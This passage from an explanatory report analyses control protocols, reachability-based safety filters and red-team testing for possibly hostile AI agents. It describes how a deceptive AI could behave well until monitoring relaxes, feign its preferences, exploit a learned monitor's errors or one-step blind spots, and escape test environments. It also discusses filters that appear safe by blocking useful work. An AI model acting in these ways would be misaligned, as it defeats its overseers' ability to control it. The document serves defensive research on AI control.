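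They compared this method with a policy that always guards against every type, using 1,000 simulated trials for each kind of opponent. In this table, unfinished trials include collisions and other failures:

| Simulated person | Failures, worst-case policy | Failures, belief-based policy | Unfinished, worst-case policy | Unfinished, belief-based policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary who obeys the inference hypothesis | 22.3% | 5.7% | 84.6% | 5.9% |
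| Adversary who can violate it | 8.1% | 36.4% | 84.4% | 36.4% |
| Person heading for a goal, with some random movement | 5.2% | 0.5% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

The belief-based policy was both safer and much more useful while the hypothesis held, but its failure rate rose more than sixfold against an adversary that could violate it. Both policies were trained with reinforcement learning, which explains why even the worst-case policy sometimes failed. In a simpler version that could be solved accurately on a grid, neither policy failed while the hypothesis held, and the belief-based policy took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the worst-case policy. When the car set ε to 0.2 but the person could use moves from types with a probability as low as 0.05, the belief-based policy failed in 3.3% of trials and the worst-case policy in none.

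### Learning from an opponent who can pretend

Fisac and colleagues can learn from flight data because they assume that the disturbance is a fixed, though unknown, function of the drone's state. This assumption is more plausible for wind, which doesn't change in response to being measured, than for an AI, which might behave well until the protocol relaxes.

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant is hostile, and expects a hostile assistant to misbehave in 5% of its steps. After 47 steps without misbehaviour, the chance of hostility falls below 1% by Bayes' rule. If ε is 1%, the protocol now excludes hostile moves from the game. But a hostile assistant waiting for this moment would also have behaved well for 47 steps, so good behaviour is no evidence against it. If the firm considers no other hostile type, the probability stays at 10%.

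Research on security games shows how an opponent can exploit a defender who learns. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. The attacker also knows how often the guard is at each target. If the defender knows the attacker's gains, the best plan is to guard A three quarters of the time and B the rest. The attacker then expects to gain 0.75 from either target, and the defender expects to lose 0.25.

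If the defender has to infer the gains from the attacker's choices, the attacker can act as though both targets were worth 1. The defender then guards each target half the time. The attacker chooses A and expects to gain 1.5, while the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5.

Gan and colleagues prove that, in security games of this kind, the attacker can always do as well as possible by misleading the defender into a maximin strategy, which is best against the worst possible attacker and which the defender could have calculated without observing anyone. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the result doesn't hold for all leader-follower games, but a more general connection with the defender's worst-case payoff remains. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in various settings the follower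 can always compute false preferences that are optimal or nearly optimal.

The defender can discourage pretence by announcing in advance how it will use what it learns. In the guard example, it could reduce the protection of B from 50% to 49% whenever the targets appear equally valuable. An attacker who claims to value them equally must then attack B to keep up the pretence, and expects to gain 0.51, which is less than the 0.75 available from honest behaviour.

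This solution works only if the attacker keeps up the pretence. Gan and colleagues assume it does, because their game repeats many times and a change in behaviour would reveal the deception. An AI that needs only one irreversible action doesn't have this reason to stay consistent. Pretence can also do more damage when the protocol is learning a capability bound. The misled defender in the guard example keeps its worst-case protection, but in the currency example, a protocol that infers from a year of small losses that c is 50 is no longer protected against larger losses.

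It therefore seems safe to use observations of an untrusted AI to loosen the bound on its moves, but not to tighten it. A single loss of 300 euros proves that c is at least 300, but c could be more than 50 even after any number of small losses. The protocol can still learn about other parts of the system, such as the environment's responses, as in Baheri and Wei's method.

### The dispute over pessimism

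Critics of worst-case modelling can point out that the car that planned for the worst case failed to finish 54.5% of trials with an ordinary person in the road. A firm would probably switch off a protocol that blocked half its work, and would then have no protection.

Bajcsy and Fisac also worry about overcaution, but they prefer a worst-case opponent to a statistical one. With a worst-case opponent, the analysis doesn't have to estimate how likely each action is, and it includes unusual behaviour that is poorly represented in the data. They also warn that even a high-confidence statistical assurance allows very rare events with dramatic consequences. This argument is stronger for a hostile AI than for a pedestrian, because a hostile AI may deliberately choose an action that honest AIs rarely take.

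The performance lost by assuming the worst case varies a great deal. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a simulation in which a robot arm and a person reach for objects on the same table. A worst-case policy completed 97.0% of tasks in an average of 2.6 seconds, while a policy that predicted how the person would react completed 98.1% in 1.9 seconds. The predictive policy's collision rate was 1.9% with people like those in its training data, compared with 1.4% for the worst-case policy. The predictive policy's rate doubled to 3.8% when the person always went for the object that the robot seemed to want. For a supervised AI, taking 0.7 seconds longer and completing about one fewer task in a hundred would be a modest sacrifice for guarding against deliberate opposition.

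In the currency example, the protocol rests on the same pessimistic assumption about the assistant's intentions in every row of the table, yet an honest assistant can make 80 exchanges in one case and none in another. The difference comes from what the assistant can do, which the firm can change. If the bank rejects any exchange that would lose more than 50 euros, the first row applies regardless of the assistant's intentions. Faster reporting also helps. If the total were one hour old instead of four, the threshold would be 1,000 − 2c, and even with c = 250 an honest assistant could make 52 exchanges without pausing.

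The objection is strongest when the work requires the same action that could cause the harm. A cap on transfers doesn't help if the firm needs to make large payments and can't tell which ones are legitimate. Unless it finds a reliable check, the firm must give the work to someone it trusts or accept some risk of harm.

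## How well do reachability methods work on language models?

A neural network can learn a state from text when an engineer can't list the relevant facts about an assistant by hand. Since September 2025, several research groups have trained value functions and safety filters for language models in this way. In driving simulations, more cars reached their goal safely with such a filter than with a monitor that looked only one step ahead. But no learned filter guarantees safety, and most of the studies don't include a hostile player.

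### Turning text into a state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, so an exact state has to include the model's stored record of that text, which grows with every token. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) instead uses a fixed-size state consisting of the numbers that the model's twentieth layer computes for the latest token. It also assumes greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, so that each state leads to exactly one next state. With this smaller state, the Markov assumption holds only approximately, because two texts can produce nearly the same numbers and still continue differently.

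An agent also changes the world outside the text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines failure by outcomes. For a shopping assistant, the margin ℓ is the budget minus the total in the cart, regardless of how the assistant describes its purchases. The paper's filter, ReGuard, receives this margin from a simulator during training. After training, it receives only text, such as the contents of a web page, which it encodes as its state.

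ReGuard does this encoding with its own language model, so an untrusted agent can't mislead it by distorting the agent's internal state, though the agent could still mislead it by tampering with the text. Karnik and Bansal take the state from inside the supervised model, so their method is still vulnerable to distortion of that state, which was the weakness in Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem.

### Training on outcomes

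ReGuard is a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned by trial and error. It estimates Q(z, a), the smallest margin that will occur if the agent takes action a in state z and ReGuard then does its best to avoid failure. The training rule is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min { ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

where s′ is the state of the world after the action, z′ is ReGuard's encoding of it, and γ is 0.99. If Q is positive, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest Q. The same network thus serves as both the monitor and the fallback policy.

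In the driving task, a simulated car moves at constant speed and has to pass two round obstacles to reach the far end of a road. At each step the model reads a description of the scene and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. For this task, the training rule has an extra term for reaching the goal. The car's true state consists of three numbers, while ReGuard's encoding of the text contains about 379,000. To measure the effect of working from text, Pandya and colleagues trained another filter on the true state. Training it took one hour on a graphics card, compared with 66 hours for ReGuard.

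They first let each system do all the steering:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on that filter's judgements | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
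| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The second and fourth systems learned from a judge's opinion of each action instead of from crashes. This worked well only when the judge had access to the true state. ReGuard came close to that result without a judge, but it needed a simulator that reports crashes reliably, and few of the tasks that firms give to agents have one.

ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor. It recognised 99% of safe actions, meaning those from which its fallback policy could still recover, but only 56% of unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. For a protocol, missing unsafe actions is the dangerous kind of error. If an AI proposed three different unsafe actions and the monitor's errors were independent, at least one would get through 82% of the time. GPT-5 made the opposite error, recognising 92% of unsafe actions but only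 2% of safe ones, so as a monitor it would have blocked almost everything.

In the shopping task, the assistant has to bring a cart's total below $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. Removing cheap items first can make success impossible long before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The Llama model that ReGuard is based on succeeded from five, but with so few carts the difference could easily be due to chance.

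In the third task, the model only gives advice, and another language model plays the driver. ReGuard's prompt already contains the safe action, so the task tests how well it can phrase a warning but not whether it can find that action. With ReGuard advising at every step, 84.9% of ordinary drivers reached the goal, compared with 82.4% when the advice came from the model before training. The gap was larger among drivers who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, where 53.3% reached the goal with ReGuard and 42.9% with the model before training.

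Ordinary drivers' success rate rose from 44.9% without advice to 64.2% with ReGuard advising only when it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. ReGuard still intervened in 62.1% of steps.

### Why looking one step ahead is too late

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a monitor that blocks unsafe output but has no fallback policy. They trained a version to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash, and let it stop the simulation when it predicted one, although a real car can't stop instantly in front of an obstacle. This version had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but it didn't increase the number of cars that reached the goal.

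They then gave LlamaGuard a good fallback policy, the model that had reached the goal in 81.9% of trials when it did all the steering. The success rate hardly improved, because LlamaGuard raised the alarm only when the next step would cause a crash, and by then no steering could prevent it. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three of the agents it supervised, because it intervened while its fallback policy could still work.

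The original payments game has the same problem. A one-step monitor would grant the credential because s1 isn't itself a failure, even though the AI can force harm from s1. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this weakness in many guardrails that judge text one token or one step at a time.

Halting is a better fallback for a payments assistant than for a car. If every transfer needs approval, a one-step monitor that can identify wrong transfers is enough.

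### Predicting where a text is heading

Karnik and Bansal apply reachability to the text itself. Their method, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, the control engineer's counterpart of the attractor. A failure is a text that a classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, considers offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability of offensiveness that the classifier assigns, and the value function is

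V(zₜ) = min over times τ from t to T of ℓ(z_τ)

Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one text, and V is the lowest margin in the rest of that text, so this formula has no maximum or minimum over anybody's choices. A negative V therefore means that offensive text will follow if nobody intervenes, whereas from a state in the attractor the AI can force harm whatever the protocol does.

Karnik and Bansal trained small networks to estimate V for five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. One version learns from every step of a text, and another learns only from how the text ends. For Llama 2, the first version flagged 98.5% of offensive completions and passed 75.0% of inoffensive ones. Only about 14% of Llama 2's completions on their main test set were offensive, so out of every 1,000 completions, this version would flag 139 offensive and 215 inoffensive ones, and about 61% of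 its alarms would be false. On average, it anticipated offensive completions by 7 to 10 tokens.

BRT-Align can also steer the text. When V falls below a threshold, it tries small random changes to the model's internal state and uses the one that gives the highest V. The next table shows how often this made an offensive completion inoffensive. SaP and RE-Control are earlier methods that also adjust the internal state.

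| Model | BRT-Align | SaP | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.8% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 73.1% | 19.0% | 48.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 69.4% | 21.6% | 38.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 54.0% | 29.9% | 16.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.4% | 40.3% | 40.4% |

These rates may be too favourable, because the classifier that defined failure during training also scored the results, so any failure it missed counted as a success. The steered texts were also less coherent, and one included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

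Tests that use greedy decoding miss another part of the risk, because deployed models often sample the next token at random from their predicted probabilities. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) examined four models that gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. The models still assigned some probability to harmful continuations, with scores ranging from 0.004 to 0.211.

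Kapoor and colleagues calculate these probabilities instead of learning them. They follow only the most likely tokens at each step, a technique from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025). They then add up the probabilities of the continuations that a classifier labels harmful. The result is a lower bound because they discard unlikely tokens. If they keep 90% of the probability at each of ten steps, the calculation may cover only 35% of the total probability.

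### Constraints in ordinary language

ReGuard and BRT-Align each learn one definition of failure and must be retrained if that definition changes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single filter that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter supervises simulated robot arms and uses language only to name the constraint.

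With camera images as input, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes when the robot had to move a block, but task completion fell from 100% to 40%. When the robot had to wipe a surface, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt it removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did better at enforcing the order in which the robot picked up three blocks. The robot followed the order in 80% of episodes with the filter and in none without it.

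In tests where the robot headed straight for an object, it hit the one it had to avoid in 26% of trials and touched a permitted one in 74%, so the filter distinguished between them. It hardly did so with objects it hadn't encountered in training, where the figures were 52% and 60%. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee that the robot obeys the constraint.

They also tested whether vision-language models could recognise failures from images, so that nobody would have to program a margin for each constraint. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of failures, and GPT-5.5 detected 52.8%. The filter therefore learned from distances that the simulator measured.

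### Predictions on newer models

The language models in the ReGuard and BRT-Align studies are much weaker than those of late 2026. ReGuard supervised small Llama models, and the largest model in the BRT-Align study was gpt-oss-20b. A current model might steer the simulated car well without special training, so ReGuard's large lead over general-purpose models may no longer exist.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of lookahead on newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash. A language model forecasts the consequences of each proposed action, and a gate blocks actions predicted to be dangerous. In digital office tasks, the gate raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. But in simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose for only one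 agent and fell for the other three. The gate also multiplied token use by about six in the office tasks and three in the household tasks.

Forecasts of later steps were much less reliable than forecasts of the next one. Some models kept a high overall accuracy while missing many dangerous cases, because most steps were harmless. For a protocol, the share of dangerous cases caught matters more than overall accuracy.

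Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts caused the improvement in safety. When they replaced one agent's forecasts with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts raised the agent's safety score to 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, but lowered its completion score from 82.4 to 13.7. A filter can thus seem safe mainly because it keeps the agent from completing its tasks.

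Replacing the forecasts with actual results from a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, didn't eliminate violations either. The sandbox checked each action, but the agent could still cause harm later. These gates don't use a value function trained on outcomes, so the results aren't direct evidence against ReGuard. But the same test with reversed predictions would be useful for any learned filter.

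### One-player problems and games

In the ReGuard and language-conditioned filter studies, the calculation includes only the filter's choices, and the simulated world follows fixed rules, so neither method solves a game. BRT-Align's value function involves no choices.

This matters less for ReGuard than it might seem, because the filter can replace every action the agent proposes. An exact solution to the one-player problem would therefore be safe with any agent, including a hostile one. A game model is needed when the filter can't override an opponent, such as a seller who raises prices while the assistant is shopping, or an AI that can schedule transfers without approval.

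ReGuard's value function also averages over random outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a margin of +1 with probability 99% and −10 with probability 1%. The average is +0.89, so the filter would allow the action even though it sometimes causes a large loss.

A learned solution isn't exact, and a hostile agent can look for its errors. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) found that value functions trained only on a fallback policy's behaviour were inaccurate for the task policy's actions. An untrusted AI might propose actions that are even less like the training data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes some filters for robots in which the margin is also learned, as a classifier, and the value function is trained in a learned simulation of the world. An error in any of these parts can make an unsafe state look safe.

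Including an opponent in training would expose some of these errors. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train an attacking and a defending language model against each other. This is a real two-player game, but its rewards come from comparing answers in pairs. The method produces a more resilient model, but it doesn't calculate a set of safe states.

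| Work | Who makes choices in the calculation | Basis of the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | The filter | Experiments |
| Karnik and Bansal | Nobody | Experiments |
| Tabbara and colleagues | The filter | Experiments |
| Paulus and colleagues | An attacker and a defender | Experiments |
| Baheri and Wei | Any AI behind the filter, and nature | Proof, under stated assumptions |

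### What the proofs cover

Some researchers have tried to prove that a filter inside a language model works. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, use a control barrier function b, which is positive in states that count as safe. The filter adjusts the model's internal state so that

rate of change of b ≥ −αb

for some positive constant α. The closer b is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so in continuous time it never becomes negative. This avoids the need to look ahead, provided the filter can always make the necessary adjustment. But Tran and colleagues have to learn b from examples of safe and unsafe text, and they state that the guarantee depends on whether b captures the intended meaning of safety. If b is positive for a harmful text, the filter can satisfy the condition perfectly and still let that text through.

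In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that their filter keeps a model's internal state at a fixed distance from the boundary of the region a classifier labels toxic. The proof concerns an idealised model in which the state changes continuously and the filter can make corrections of any size. A real language model's state changes in discrete steps, layer by layer and token by token. Singh and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't cover deployed models.

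In 150 trials on a model with only two tokens, the filter always kept the model from crossing the toxicity boundary. But in 1.3% of the trials the model came closer to the boundary than the required distance, probably because the program updated the filter at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates.

Singh and colleagues need a simplified language model because their proof describes the model's inner workings. Baheri and Wei's certificate describes only the agent's tools, so it can cover a real model, but it doesn't cover harms that the engineer failed to list. A learned filter may catch some of those harms. If the learned filter checks the agent's proposals first, and the certified filter checks everything the learned filter passes on, the agent and the learned filter count as one controller, so the certificate still holds however many mistakes the learned filter makes.

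## How does a game-theoretic guarantee compare with adversarial testing?

In a control evaluation, a red team acts as a hostile AI attacking a protocol and measures how often harm results. The red team attacks the real system or a close copy, so it doesn't need a model of states and moves. A game-theoretic certificate needs such a model, but it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Testing can underestimate the risk because it may miss the worst attack. A certificate won't underestimate the risk if its assumptions hold, though it may overestimate it.

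### Lower and upper bounds on the worst case

For a fixed protocol, the worst-case risk is the probability of harm under the most harmful AI strategy. No strategy that a red team tries can have a higher probability of harm than that, so

risk of the best attack found ≤ worst-case risk ≤ certificate

The first inequality holds whether or not anybody has a correct model. The second depends on the certificate's assumptions.

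In Baheri and Wei's grid study, the certificate was 0.072 and the exact worst-case risk was 0.009. The adversary already knew the worst strategy the filter permitted, which a red team would first have to find. Baheri and Wei also ran two other controllers behind the same filter for 40,000 episodes each. One was competent at the task and the other chose permitted actions at random. Both had a harm rate of 0.000 to three decimal places, so a red team that had tried only these two strategies would have estimated the risk at less than a tenth of its true worst-case value.

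Outside a simulation, nobody knows the exact figure. If a firm's best attack succeeds 1% of the time and its certificate is 7%, the worst case could be anywhere in between. The two numbers don't reveal whether the red team missed a better attack or the certificate is too cautious. Suppose the firm tolerates a risk of 5%:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| An attack succeeds 30% of the time | The protocol exceeds the limit |
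| The best attack found succeeds 1% of the time | The worst case may still exceed the limit |
| The certificate is 3% | The protocol is within the limit if the assumptions hold |
| The certificate is 60% | The protocol may still be within the limit |

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a red team runs the same attack in n independent episodes and no harm occurs. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

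(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean episodes | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 150 | 2% |
| 1,050 | 0.29% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

The first two rows match Baheri and Wei's test, which ran seven controllers for 150 episodes each, or 1,050 in total. The limit of 0.29% applies only to the average of the seven controllers' rates of harm. Six harmless controllers and one that does harm in 2% of its episodes would average 0.29%, so pooling the episodes gives no better limit for the most dangerous controller than its own 150 episodes do.

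A clean record is also a weak basis for prediction. If every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the test, then after n clean episodes the probability that the next m are clean too is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 150 clean episodes, the firm can be 95% sure only that the next seven will be clean. The chance that the next 150 are all clean is about 50%. A firm with good reasons to think p was tiny could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons, not from the test.

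For software, the number of episodes isn't always an obstacle. If one episode in a simulated bank takes a minute and costs ten euro cents, a thousand copies running in parallel can finish three million episodes in 50 hours for 300,000 euros. With the same setup, showing a risk below one in a billion would take almost six years and cost 300 million euros.

All these limits assume that the testers notice every harmful episode. If they recognise only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

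### Three million trials of the wrong attack

The rule of three applies to one fixed strategy, or to random draws from a fixed mix of strategies. With a mix, it bounds only the average risk. Suppose one strategy in ten million always succeeds and the rest never do. Three million random draws have about a 74% chance of missing the successful one. If they miss it, the test correctly bounds the average risk at one in a million, but an AI that knows the successful strategy can use it every time.

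Random sampling makes more sense for hardware faults or bad weather than for a hostile AI. Faults and weather don't depend on where the protocol is weak, but a hostile AI can choose its strategy to exploit those weaknesses.

Trying every strategy is rarely possible. In Baheri and Wei's simulated file system, the agent has five tools besides HALT and can make ten calls. This allows almost ten million sequences of calls, and many more strategies, because the agent can react to what the tools return. For a fixed filter, robust value iteration covers every strategy with at most 960 updates, one for each of the 96 available combinations of state and action at each of the ten steps. It needs so few because many sequences lead to the same state, and the calculation treats them alike from then on. Treating them alike is an error if they differ in some way that matters.

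### The limits of reliability testing

Aircraft software engineers faced the problem of measuring tiny failure rates long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system at that limit fails about once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

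Repairing errors as they appear doesn't reduce the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli look at a program whose probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd error would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. A firm that patches its protocol after every successful attack may see a similarly encouraging trend. The remaining weaknesses are then the ones that are hardest for its red team to find, though a more capable AI might find them sooner.

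Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini (1993) on the same limit for software that needs ultra-high dependability. It adds that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but notes that such levels are difficult to demonstrate that way.

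Engineers sometimes try to get around the limit by multiplying failure rates. Suppose a wrong transfer goes through only if two checks both fail. After 3,000 clean trials of each check, the firm can say that each fails at most 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both checks fail at most once in a million transfers, so 6,000 trials seem to establish a bound that would otherwise take three million.

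Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot justify the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. With more reliable programs, an experiment might not reveal the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, joint failures would occur at a rate on the order of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, about a thousand times higher, there is still a 92% chance that a 100-year test produces no joint failure.

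Independence is even less plausible when the opponent is a hostile AI, because it can look for a transfer that fools both checks.

Certificates are partly subject to this difficulty too. Baheri and Wei can bound the risk of a long task from single-step data only by making the Markov assumption, which logs can refute but never confirm. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that experiments can show a model of joint failures to be inaccurate but can't establish that it is accurate for extremely reliable software.

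### What testing finds that a model omits

Adversarial testing uses the real system, where every possible move is available, including those no engineer knows about. A tester who tries to edit the payee on an approved invoice immediately finds out whether the bank's software allows it. If the game model omits that move, solving the game more accurately won't uncover it. Testing can also reveal harms that nobody included in the failure set, such as a filter that protects the bank account by deleting the payment queue.

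A game can omit a whole class of moves if it is based on a wrong belief about the environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models gained access to real systems from test environments that were supposed to be offline. A game that assumed those environments were offline would have had no move to the internet. A first search of the records also missed some of the relevant transcripts, so testers can't assume they have noticed every failure.

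Testing also covers the program that implements a protocol, whereas a proof may cover only the protocol's design. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a monitor for several simulated agents, one of which arranges medical evacuation flights. An aircraft with the protective medical marking must not carry anything unrelated to its medical function. In one scenario, the agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo manifest and then crosses, and each step is permissible on its own. The manifest's cargo field looks harmless, but the free text mentions ammunition.

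The monitor has separate parts for locations, the order of events and the content of text. In simulation, the three parts together stopped every attack with no observed false alarms, while using only one or two of them let a substantial share of attacks succeed. Kekatos and colleagues also ran the timing rules through MonPoly, an existing checker, and its results matched their own program's at every point in time.

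They also examined how the protection fails when the monitor's list of tools is incomplete or when someone can forge the evidence it reads. Such tests seem especially useful for a certificate because they show how much harm follows if an assumption is false.

### How tests and models can correct each other

A solved game gives a red team attacks to try. In the original payments game, the attractor strategy is to obtain a credential and then schedule a wrong transfer. The red team can try this on the real system before it looks for other attacks.

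The model also shows which assumptions to test directly. In the currency example, the guarantee depends on the bank rejecting any exchange that would lose more than 50 euros. A tester can attempt an exchange that would lose 60 euros. If it goes through, the firm knows from one trial that its threshold is wrong. Testing only the assistant's ordinary exchanges could take years to reveal this.

If the model is deterministic, one successful attack from a state it classifies as safe shows that at least one assumption is false. With a probabilistic certificate, the red team has to allow for chance. If the certificate bounds the probability of harm at 7.2% and the red team runs 1,000 episodes of one attack, at most 72 should end in harm on average. A count of 86 or more would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, and 100 would be strong evidence against the certificate. If the certificate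 is wrong, either an assumption is false or the logs behind it were misleading, which the certificate allows with a small probability.

The engineer can then go through the record of the attack to find the first step that departs from the model. If that step is an edit to the payee, the engineer adds the move to the model and solves the game again. As in the earlier example, s1 becomes unsafe and the filter refuses every credential until the bank locks the payee.

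An attack may also work in the model but fail on the real system. For example, the model might let the assistant schedule transfers to new payees, but the bank rejects the one the red team tries. The engineer shouldn't delete the move because of one rejection, since the bank's response might depend on the amount or the time of day. One successful attempt is enough to add an AI move to the model, but the engineer needs more than failed attempts to remove one. A rule in the bank's software that blocks all transfers to new payees could justify removing this move.

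Revising a model in this way limits which logs a firm can use to certify it. Baheri and Wei's theorem covers a firm that chooses its filter using the same logs that certify it, but not one that also uses those logs to choose the list of yes-or-no facts. Baheri and Wei recommend using separate logs for developing the model and for the certificate.

### What current empirical arguments support

Developers of the most capable models also have to judge risks for which nobody has a complete list of states and moves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The argument consists of several claims, including these:

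- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain contexts.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.

The second claim is about what the AI tends to do, which a reach-avoid game leaves out by assuming worst-case behaviour. The fourth resembles the assumption that the lists of moves and failures are complete. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This is a serious problem for tests of how a model behaves of its own accord, but it matters less in a control evaluation, where the red team supplies the hostile behaviour. The red team then has to be as good at finding attacks as the AI would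 be.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's report but affirmed that the risk is low. That judgement applies to particular models. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models are scaled up, so a low estimate for one model isn't an upper bound on the risk from a more capable successor.

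Even an upper limit on capability is hard to establish by testing. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find a limit. METR still judged, using other evidence as well, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

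METR had access to much more non-public data when it assessed the risks of automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers still have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to resist human control or seize control themselves. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game the test.

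A certificate for a payment system wouldn't depend on such judgements about the model, since it would cover the most harmful sequence of permitted calls. An AI that writes research code across a company's whole infrastructure can do harm in many more ways, so listing the relevant states and moves seems much harder. For now, the company may have to rely on tests and expert judgement.
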